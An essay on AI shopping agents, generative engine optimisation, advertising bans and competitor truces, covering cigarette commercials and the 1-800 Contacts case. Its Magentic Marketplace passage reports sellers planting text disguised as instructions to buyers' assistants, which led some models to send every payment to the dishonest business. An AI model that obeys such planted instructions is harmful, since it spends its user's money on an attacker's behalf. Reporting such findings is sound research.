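When sellers have agents too, the order in which their offers arrive matters. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated up to 100 customers whose AI assistants dealt with the AI agents of 300 restaurants or building contractors. The strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed little preference for businesses near the top of the search results. But every model strongly favoured the first offer, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. In most cases, third offers almost never won.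 Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their food or cutting their prices.

Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they found, whereas buyers in Butters' model of advertising benefit from hearing about more sellers because they compare every offer.

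Some businesses also put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and text disguised as instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and disguised instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such persuasion could cost a user. They showed a model two equivalent pairs of headphones, added a sentence to one listing and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows how much more the product cost at that point.

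| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 product. That premium may be reasonable, because popularity can be a sign of quality. But in the third test, the rival's listing gave the same fact in different words, saying that one buyer in ten returned the product, so any premium there came from the wording alone. Claude's figures are low partly because it reacted strongly to price. When the prices were equal, the experts' recommendation still swayed it.

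Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence on position is more encouraging. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI shoppers looked at more products than people do and were less deterred by a low ranking. Position affected their choices mainly when they were set to a low level of reasoning. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports less position bias in most language models than in people. A provider that saves money by having its assistant reason less may therefore expose users to more of this bias.

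### Writing pages for AI systems

Generative engine optimisation means writing web pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them. It resembles the older practice of getting pages to the top of search results, but fewer places are available. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer shopping questions by naming brands directly instead of listing links.

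If the number of recommendations is fixed, a seller can gain some only if others lose them. Suppose eight sellers of similar mousepads each win an eighth of 10,000 sales made through an assistant and earn $10 per sale. One pays a consultant $2,000 to rewrite its page, and its share rises by 5.6 percentage points, the average that Allouah and colleagues found for GPT-4.1. It sells 560 more mousepads and gains $3,600 after the consultant's fee. If all eight do the same and the effects cancel out, each seller's sales stay the same and together they have spent $16,000. A new version of the assistant with different biases could lead them to pay for rewrites again.

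Rewriting a product page makes it more informative if it adds facts the shopping assistant needs. If a seller publishes its shoe widths, for example, a runner with wide feet may get a better shoe, and the seller may get fewer returns. Users gain from this kind of rewriting even if every seller does it, and total welfare rises if the gains exceed the cost.

The evidence so far points more towards a contest. Buecheler and colleagues wrote 12 truthful versions of one description, with the same facts and sales claims. GPT-4o accepted a price premium of between 2.3% and 8.0%, depending on the version. They also cite earlier work in which sellers planted text that made real search assistants promote their products and discredit rivals. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended every product less often, a result that resembles a prisoner's dilemma. None of these studies measured whether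 optimised pages led to purchases that suited users better, which would show that the information had improved.

### What an assistant needs to protect its user

An assistant has to be independent of sellers, including any that advertise with its provider. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored e-books led many more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. When participants could swap their book for $1, the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the chatbot and search groups, so the experiments don't show that the steering left people with books they valued less.

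An assistant can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. If a maker of expensive shoes pays for the assistant, the assistant might ask about wet pavement and sore knees but never about the user's budget. Every answer it gives could be true, so checking for false claims would not reveal the steering.

A better prompt probably won't be enough to make assistants resist planted claims, since telling models to ignore position had so little effect. A developer could make the assistant wait for several offers before accepting one, which would remove much of the reward for answering first. The assistant could also compare the products several times, in a different order each time, and choose the one it picks most often. To check claims about awards or safety, it needs a source that the seller doesn't control.

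The assistant also needs accurate information about what its user wants. The AI shoppers in Allouah and colleagues' main tests had to guess their users' preferences. When the researchers told them to prioritise price, it affected their choices much more, and the shop's endorsement affected them less. But users can't list every preference. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. In the model, if enough qualities matter, people do better by meeting two candidates themselves than by letting a slightly inaccurate clone search an unlimited number.

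A perfectly accurate assistant isn't always best for users, though, because sellers take its behaviour into account when they set prices. Hadfield and Koh also describe work by Dai and Koh in which distorted AI choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. Suppose a shop with no rivals sells shoes that each user values at $100. If every assistant will pay up to $100, the shop charges $100 and users gain nothing. If every assistant refuses to pay more than $80, the shop will charge $80 if it can still make a profit, and each user gains $20. But if the shoes cost $90 to supply, the shop won't sell at $80, and users go without shoes they would have been glad to buy at $95.

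## Ending an advertising contest by law or by agreement

The eight mousepad sellers who each paid $2,000 to win over a shopping assistant would all have been better off if none of them had paid. They could have agreed to stop, or a government could have stopped them. The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971. Between 2004 and 2013, the online lens seller 1-800 Contacts and its rivals agreed not to advertise on searches for each other's names. Both the ban and the agreements removed some ads that contained useful information.

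### Cigarette commercials and the replies to them

From July 1967, American broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. The requirement came from the Fairness Doctrine, which obliged broadcasters to cover both sides of controversial issues. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* (Tremblay and Tremblay, 1999) puts the requirement at one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette commercials. By 1970 the free airtime was worth about $75 million a year.

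In 1969 the cigarette companies told Congress they would jointly stop advertising on television and radio if it protected them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Congress instead banned cigarette commercials from the air, starting on 2 January 1971. According to Reason's *Cowboys, Camels, and Kids*, Philip Morris spent $1.25 million on commercials the day before. Once the commercials ended, broadcasters no longer had to carry anti-smoking messages in reply, and most of those messages disappeared too.

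The table combines the Federal Trade Commission's figures for spending with the Department of Agriculture's for smoking.

| Year | Cigarette companies' advertising and promotion | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | $312 million | 4,280 |
| 1970 | $361 million | 3,985 |
| 1971 | $252 million | 4,037 |
| 1973 | $248 million | 4,148 |

In 1970 cigarette companies spent $217 million on television and radio advertising and $144 million on other advertising. In 1971, with broadcast advertising banned, they spent $252 million on other advertising, so they saved only about half of their former broadcast budget. Smoking per adult fell by 7% in the three years to 1970, while free anti-smoking messages were on the air, and rose by 4% in the next three years.

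Taxes, incomes and health news also affect smoking, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the ban. James Hamilton tried to isolate it in 1972 and, according to Johnson's *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (1988), found that the ban did not significantly reduce total demand. Hamilton had very little data from after the ban, but Bishop and Yoo later reached much the same conclusion with a more complex model.

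### Did the ban free the companies from a dilemma?

If cigarette advertising only moved smokers between brands, the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a ban would have saved them money without reducing their sales. Some of the evidence fits this account. *The Effect of the 1971 Advertising Ban on Behavior in the Cigarette Industry* (Gallet, 1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on demand before or after 1971. In 1988, Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin studied how tobacco companies' share prices responded to news about the ban. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so if these shares beat the market when the ban became more likely, investors probably thought it would help the companies. Mitchell and Mulherin concluded that the ban did help them, but later studies using the same method leave the evidence mixed.

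Profits can also rise because competition weakens. In *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, Eckard (1991) compared several measures of competition before and after the ban. He concluded that the ban had reduced competition, and found that the industry's profits rose. Gallet also found that advertising had stimulated competition before 1971. In Tremblay and Tremblay's analysis, the weaker competition raised cigarette prices, much as more expensive advertising can raise prices and profits in Chen and colleagues' model.

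A very small price rise would have been worth more to the companies than the advertising they saved. Total advertising fell by $109 million, or 0.4 cents for each of the roughly 27 billion packs Americans bought in 1970. If the ban let the companies charge one cent more per pack, smokers paid them about $270 million a year extra, over twice the saving. So we can't tell from the profit figures how much of the gain came from escaping a dilemma and how much came from charging smokers more.

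Newer brands may have lost as well. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that Quebec's ban on advertising to children helped older, better-known cereals at the expense of newer ones. An established brand needs advertising less because people already know it exists.

The companies saved money, and their 1969 offer suggests they expected to. It is less certain that the ban helped them mainly by releasing them from a dilemma, because the ban also weakened competition and removed their most visible critics. A 1979 article in the magazine *Regulation*, now in the Cato Institute's online archive, called the ban one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes.

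### What smokers lost

Suppose the commercials raised smoking by 2% and the anti-smoking messages lowered it by 5%. Ending the commercials alone would reduce smoking by about 2%, but ending both would increase it by about 3%. Hamilton estimated that the actual messages had reduced smoking by much more than the advertising had increased it. If so, the ban probably harmed smokers by removing the anti-smoking messages.

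Tremblay and Tremblay point to an effect in the other direction, since a higher price also leads people to smoke less. They argue that earlier studies found no benefit from advertising restrictions because those studies ignored this effect. Whichever effect was larger, people heard fewer facts about a serious risk. That was a loss if we judge by how close people come to the choice they would make with accurate facts, though pack warnings and news reports partly made up for it.

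Congress could have banned the tobacco commercials and paid to keep the replies on the air. In *Tobacco Advertising*, Saffer and Chaloupka estimate that a comprehensive set of advertising bans reduces tobacco consumption by 6.3%, and that $1.5 billion of public education over five years could reduce tobacco use by about 2%. The American tobacco industry agreed to fund that education in a later legal settlement. Saffer and Chaloupka expect the settlement's ban on outdoor advertising to have little effect on its own.

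Competition had also once led cigarette makers to criticise their own product. According to a history in the Cato Institute's archive, smaller companies used blunt health claims to win smokers from larger ones, even though such claims could hurt the whole industry. Calfee (1985), an FTC economist, dates the end of these claims to the agency's 1955 advertising guides. Companies then competed over tar and nicotine until the FTC stopped that too in 1960. Filters and low-tar cigarettes protected smokers much less than the advertising implied. But the claims reminded smokers that cigarettes were dangerous, which sellers acting together would have had no reason to do.

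### An agreement among lens sellers

Search engines such as Google sell advertising space above their ordinary results. A seller can bid for a rival's name so its advertisement appears when someone searches for that rival. 1-800 Contacts sent legal threats to lens sellers whose advertisements appeared this way, and sued several of them for trademark infringement. It signed thirteen settlements and one supply agreement in which both sides promised not to bid on each other's names. Both sides also had to tell the search engine not to show their advertisements on searches for those names, even when it judged the advertisements relevant.

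The FTC challenged the agreements in 2016, and its commissioners ruled against them in 2018 by three votes to one. Chairman Simons wrote the majority opinion, *In the Matter of 1-800 Contacts, Inc*. A prescription fixes the brand and type of lens, so every seller supplies the same product. 1-800 Contacts charged more than other online sellers, whose advertisements often stressed their lower prices. In a 2012 survey, more than a third of its customers said they first bought there because they knew of no other online lens site. About 17% of searches for contact lenses used the company's name. The company promised to beat rivals' prices, but only for customers who found a lower price and contacted it, and the agreements made lower prices harder to find.

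Two economists estimated for the FTC what would have happened without the agreements. Susan Athey's model predicted that the average search for 1-800 Contacts would have shown 1.85 rival advertisements instead of 0.54, and that rivals would have got 3.5 more clicks per 100 searches. David Evans estimated 114 million more rival advertisements between January 2010 and June 2015, 145,000 more clicks and 12.3% more sales for the rivals. The two results agree only on the direction of the effect, although Simons calls them consistent. Athey's figures imply one extra click for every 37 extra advertisements, while Evans's imply one for every 790.

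1-800 Contacts argued that the settlements protected its trademark and saved legal costs. Simons replied that sellers could have protected the trademark by stating clearly in each advertisement who had placed it. He also rejected the saved legal costs as a justification, because the company hadn't shown that any of the savings reached customers. This second answer matters for any truce, because the majority asked only whether consumers gained. The dissenting commissioner would have counted savings that stayed with the sellers, as a total-welfare standard does.

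A federal appeal court threw out the FTC's case in June 2021. In the opinion, Justia's *1-800-Contacts, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the court accepted that antitrust law applies to trademark settlements but presumed that such settlements help competition. The judges wanted evidence that lens prices rose after the sellers signed the settlements, but the FTC had only compared 1-800 Contacts' prices with its rivals'. They also found that the FTC had not considered how hard it would be for private companies to enforce a clear-labelling rule. The court did not decide whether a loss of truthful advertising is itself a harm.

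The ruling therefore leaves open whether the agreements cost buyers money. Goldman (2021), in *Want to Engage in Anti-Competitive Trademark Bullying*, complains that the ruling makes such settlements "virtually immune from antitrust scrutiny". Katten's *Second Circuit Puts the Focus on Search Term Restrictions in 1-800 Contacts* interprets it more narrowly, as favouring companies that settle a genuine trademark dispute.

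### How many buyers such bidding diverts

Experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, give a better idea of what the lens sellers gave up. In *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search*, Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018) studied searches for thousands of brands. In *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, Simonov and Hill (2018) used a small share of searches in which Bing shuffled its advertisements at random, sometimes removing a brand's own advertisement from the top. The last column below gives the results from the 2021 version of the second paper.

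| Top advertisement | Clicks that rivals take (Simonov, Nosko and Rao) | Clicks that rivals take (Simonov and Hill) |
|---|---|---|
| The brand's own | 1–5% | 1–2% |
| A rival's | 18–42% | 6–15% |

The second study's figures for rivals in the top position are more reliable, because Simonov, Nosko and Rao compared brands that advertised on their own names with brands that chose not to, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

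Two well-known brands therefore face a dilemma. Each can take customers by bidding on the other's name, so each pays to advertise on its own name. Simonov and Hill report that the brands paid about $0.23 a click, but $0.60 to $1.03 for each click they would not otherwise have received. The ratio of these prices implies that only 22% to 38% of the paid clicks were extra. The rest came from people who would have reached the brand's website through the free link below. When no rival advertises, a brand's own advertisement adds only 1% to 4% to its clicks. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, found that 11% of brands in that position stopped paying for such advertising after eBay publicised an experiment showing how little it achieved.

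Many of the diverted clicks are also of little use to the people who click. When rivals held the top position, 42.6% of people who clicked on their advertisements returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with about 6% of those who clicked on the brand's own links. Simonov and Hill attribute 14.8 percentage points of this to the kind of people who click on rivals' advertisements. The other 27.8 points could come from people who mistook the rival for the brand they wanted, though some may have been deliberately browsing.

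1-800 Contacts always bid enough to keep its own advertisement on top, so the first row of the table applies. Athey's estimate of 3.5 clicks per 100 searches, which lies within the first study's range, gives 35 clicks per 1,000 searches. Suppose 15 of those people returned almost at once, while the other 20 looked at the rival's site for longer and five of them bought there, saving $20 each. Buyers would gain $100. The 15 who returned would each lose half a minute, worth about $2.50 in total at $20 an hour. The gain would exceed that loss even if only one person bought and saved $20.

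Most of that $100 is a transfer from 1-800 Contacts, so it raises consumer surplus more than total welfare. But the agreements also saved few resources, because sellers' bids are payments to the search engine and lower bids mainly reduce Google's revenue. The agreements removed information that some buyers would have used, while saving sellers money and some searchers a few seconds.

A truce between two famous brands could be better for buyers. *Market Effects of Sponsored Search Auctions* (Motta and Penta, 2022) models two equally well-known sellers and a search engine whose free results list both. When the engine sells the top position, each seller buys it on searches for its own name and pushes the rival's free link out of sight. Buyers compare less, and the sellers' costs and prices rise. The result can reverse when one seller is a newcomer missing from the free results. If enough buyers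 read past the first link, the newcomer may win the auction for the established brand's name, and buyers gain from the extra competition. The lens market looks more like the second case, since so many customers knew of only one online seller.

### What a truce among AI persuaders would remove

A truce helps users if the messages it stops mostly cancel each other out, and harms them if those messages would have helped them choose better. The best evidence is how people respond to the messages. If they switch to a cheaper seller and stay, or give up a habit once they learn its risks, the messages inform them. If each side's messages only undo the other's and prices stay the same, users lose little when the messages stop.

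AI developers and advertisers could make several kinds of agreement, with very different results by this test.

| What the parties give up | What stops | What users could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising when a user asks an assistant about a rival | Payments to the assistant's provider | News of cheaper or better products |
| All training that rewards a model for changing people's minds | The race to persuade, and many invented claims | Clearer and fuller explanations |
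| Such training, unless it also penalises false claims | Many invented claims | Little, if the penalty spares true claims |

The first option would repeat the lens agreements. The second could sacrifice useful explanations, because a model rewarded for persuading people may learn to explain a product better as well as to exaggerate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade largely by supplying more information. The third option keeps more of the useful explanations. When Wei and colleagues penalised misleading tactics, their mock prosecutors used far fewer of them and still became more persuasive.

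Nobody appears to have publicly proposed a pact of the second or third kind. The closest precedent is a voluntary accord that 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed in Munich in February 2024. They promised to work against deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video in that year's elections. The accord didn't limit how persuasive a chatbot's arguments could be.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* explains why a single company would hesitate to give up advertising based on personal data. It cites a finding by the UK competition authority that publishers earn about 70% less if they do so while their rivals don't. The article predicts that more competition among AI companies will worsen manipulation as long as this remains true. It proposes legislation that would ban manipulative design and require companies to get people's consent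 before using their data to target advertising.

### Catching a developer that cheats

A pact lasts only if cheating doesn't pay. Each of the two shoe companies in the first example earned $10 million a year if neither used an AI agent and $7 million if both did, while a company that used one alone earned $12 million. Suppose they agree to use none, and the pact ends for good if either catches the other cheating. A year of cheating gains $2 million. If there is a chance p of being caught, it also risks losing $3 million in every later year. When a company values each year's profit at δ times the previous year's, honesty pays if

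p × 3δ/(1 − δ) > 2

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a 7.4% chance of being caught is enough to deter a company from breaking the agreement, but with a δ of 0.5, the chance must be 67%. A company that expects new technology to replace its product soon has a δ closer to 0.5, so a pact among AI developers would need strong checks.

The older truces were easy to check. Anyone could see a cigarette commercial, and 1-800 Contacts monitored the advertisements that appeared on searches for its name. A truce between AI developers would be harder to check because their training rewards are private. Ordinary training on users' ratings can also make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it, so finding a persuasive model would not prove that its developer had cheated.

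The parties could let auditors inspect their training records, or they could set a limit on measured persuasion. To enforce the limit, auditors would have people talk to each model and record how much their opinions changed. This test would catch accidental persuasion as well as cheating, but it would need many participants for every new version. It would also penalise a model that changed people's minds by correcting their mistakes, unless the auditors checked whether its claims were true.

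### Newcomers and competition law

A pact between the largest developers wouldn't bind anyone else. A campaign could make a small open model more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, without help from any company that had signed. If outsiders won many customers or voters this way, the companies in the pact would soon want to leave it.

A pact that did bind everyone could protect the largest companies from competition. A new shop needs to tell people it exists, so a broad limit on AI pitches would hurt it more than it would hurt a famous rival, as Quebec's ban hurt newer cereals. A rule against rewarding false claims does less to protect large companies, because a newcomer can still truthfully say that its shoes cost $20 less.

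American competition law would probably treat these pacts differently too. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Second Circuit Upholds Settlement Agreements Among Competitors Not to Bid on Rivals' Names as Keywords*, the court's reasoning presumably allows competitors to agree to such restrictions when they settle trademark conflicts. Developers who agreed not to train for persuasion would have no trademark to protect. By the FTC's reasoning in 2018, the money they saved by ending the contest would justify their pact only if users benefited. They would also have to explain why a milder rule, such as requiring each chatbot to disclose its purpose, wouldn't work.

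An agreement to curb deception has a better defence. In a 1999 case discussed in the appeal court's opinion, the Supreme Court refused to condemn a dental association's restrictions on its members' advertising without a fuller inquiry, because the restrictions might have protected patients from claims they couldn't check. Users of AI persuaders often can't check claims either, such as what a chatbot says about a product's safety or the effects of a tax plan. That argument would not help sellers who agreed to hide their prices from each other's customers, since a buyer can check a price easily.

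Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem and also bind newcomers. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't forbid persuasion in general. A legislature that went further and banned every chatbot trained to change people's minds could repeat the mistake of 1971, because the ban would also cover chatbots trained to talk people out of smoking.
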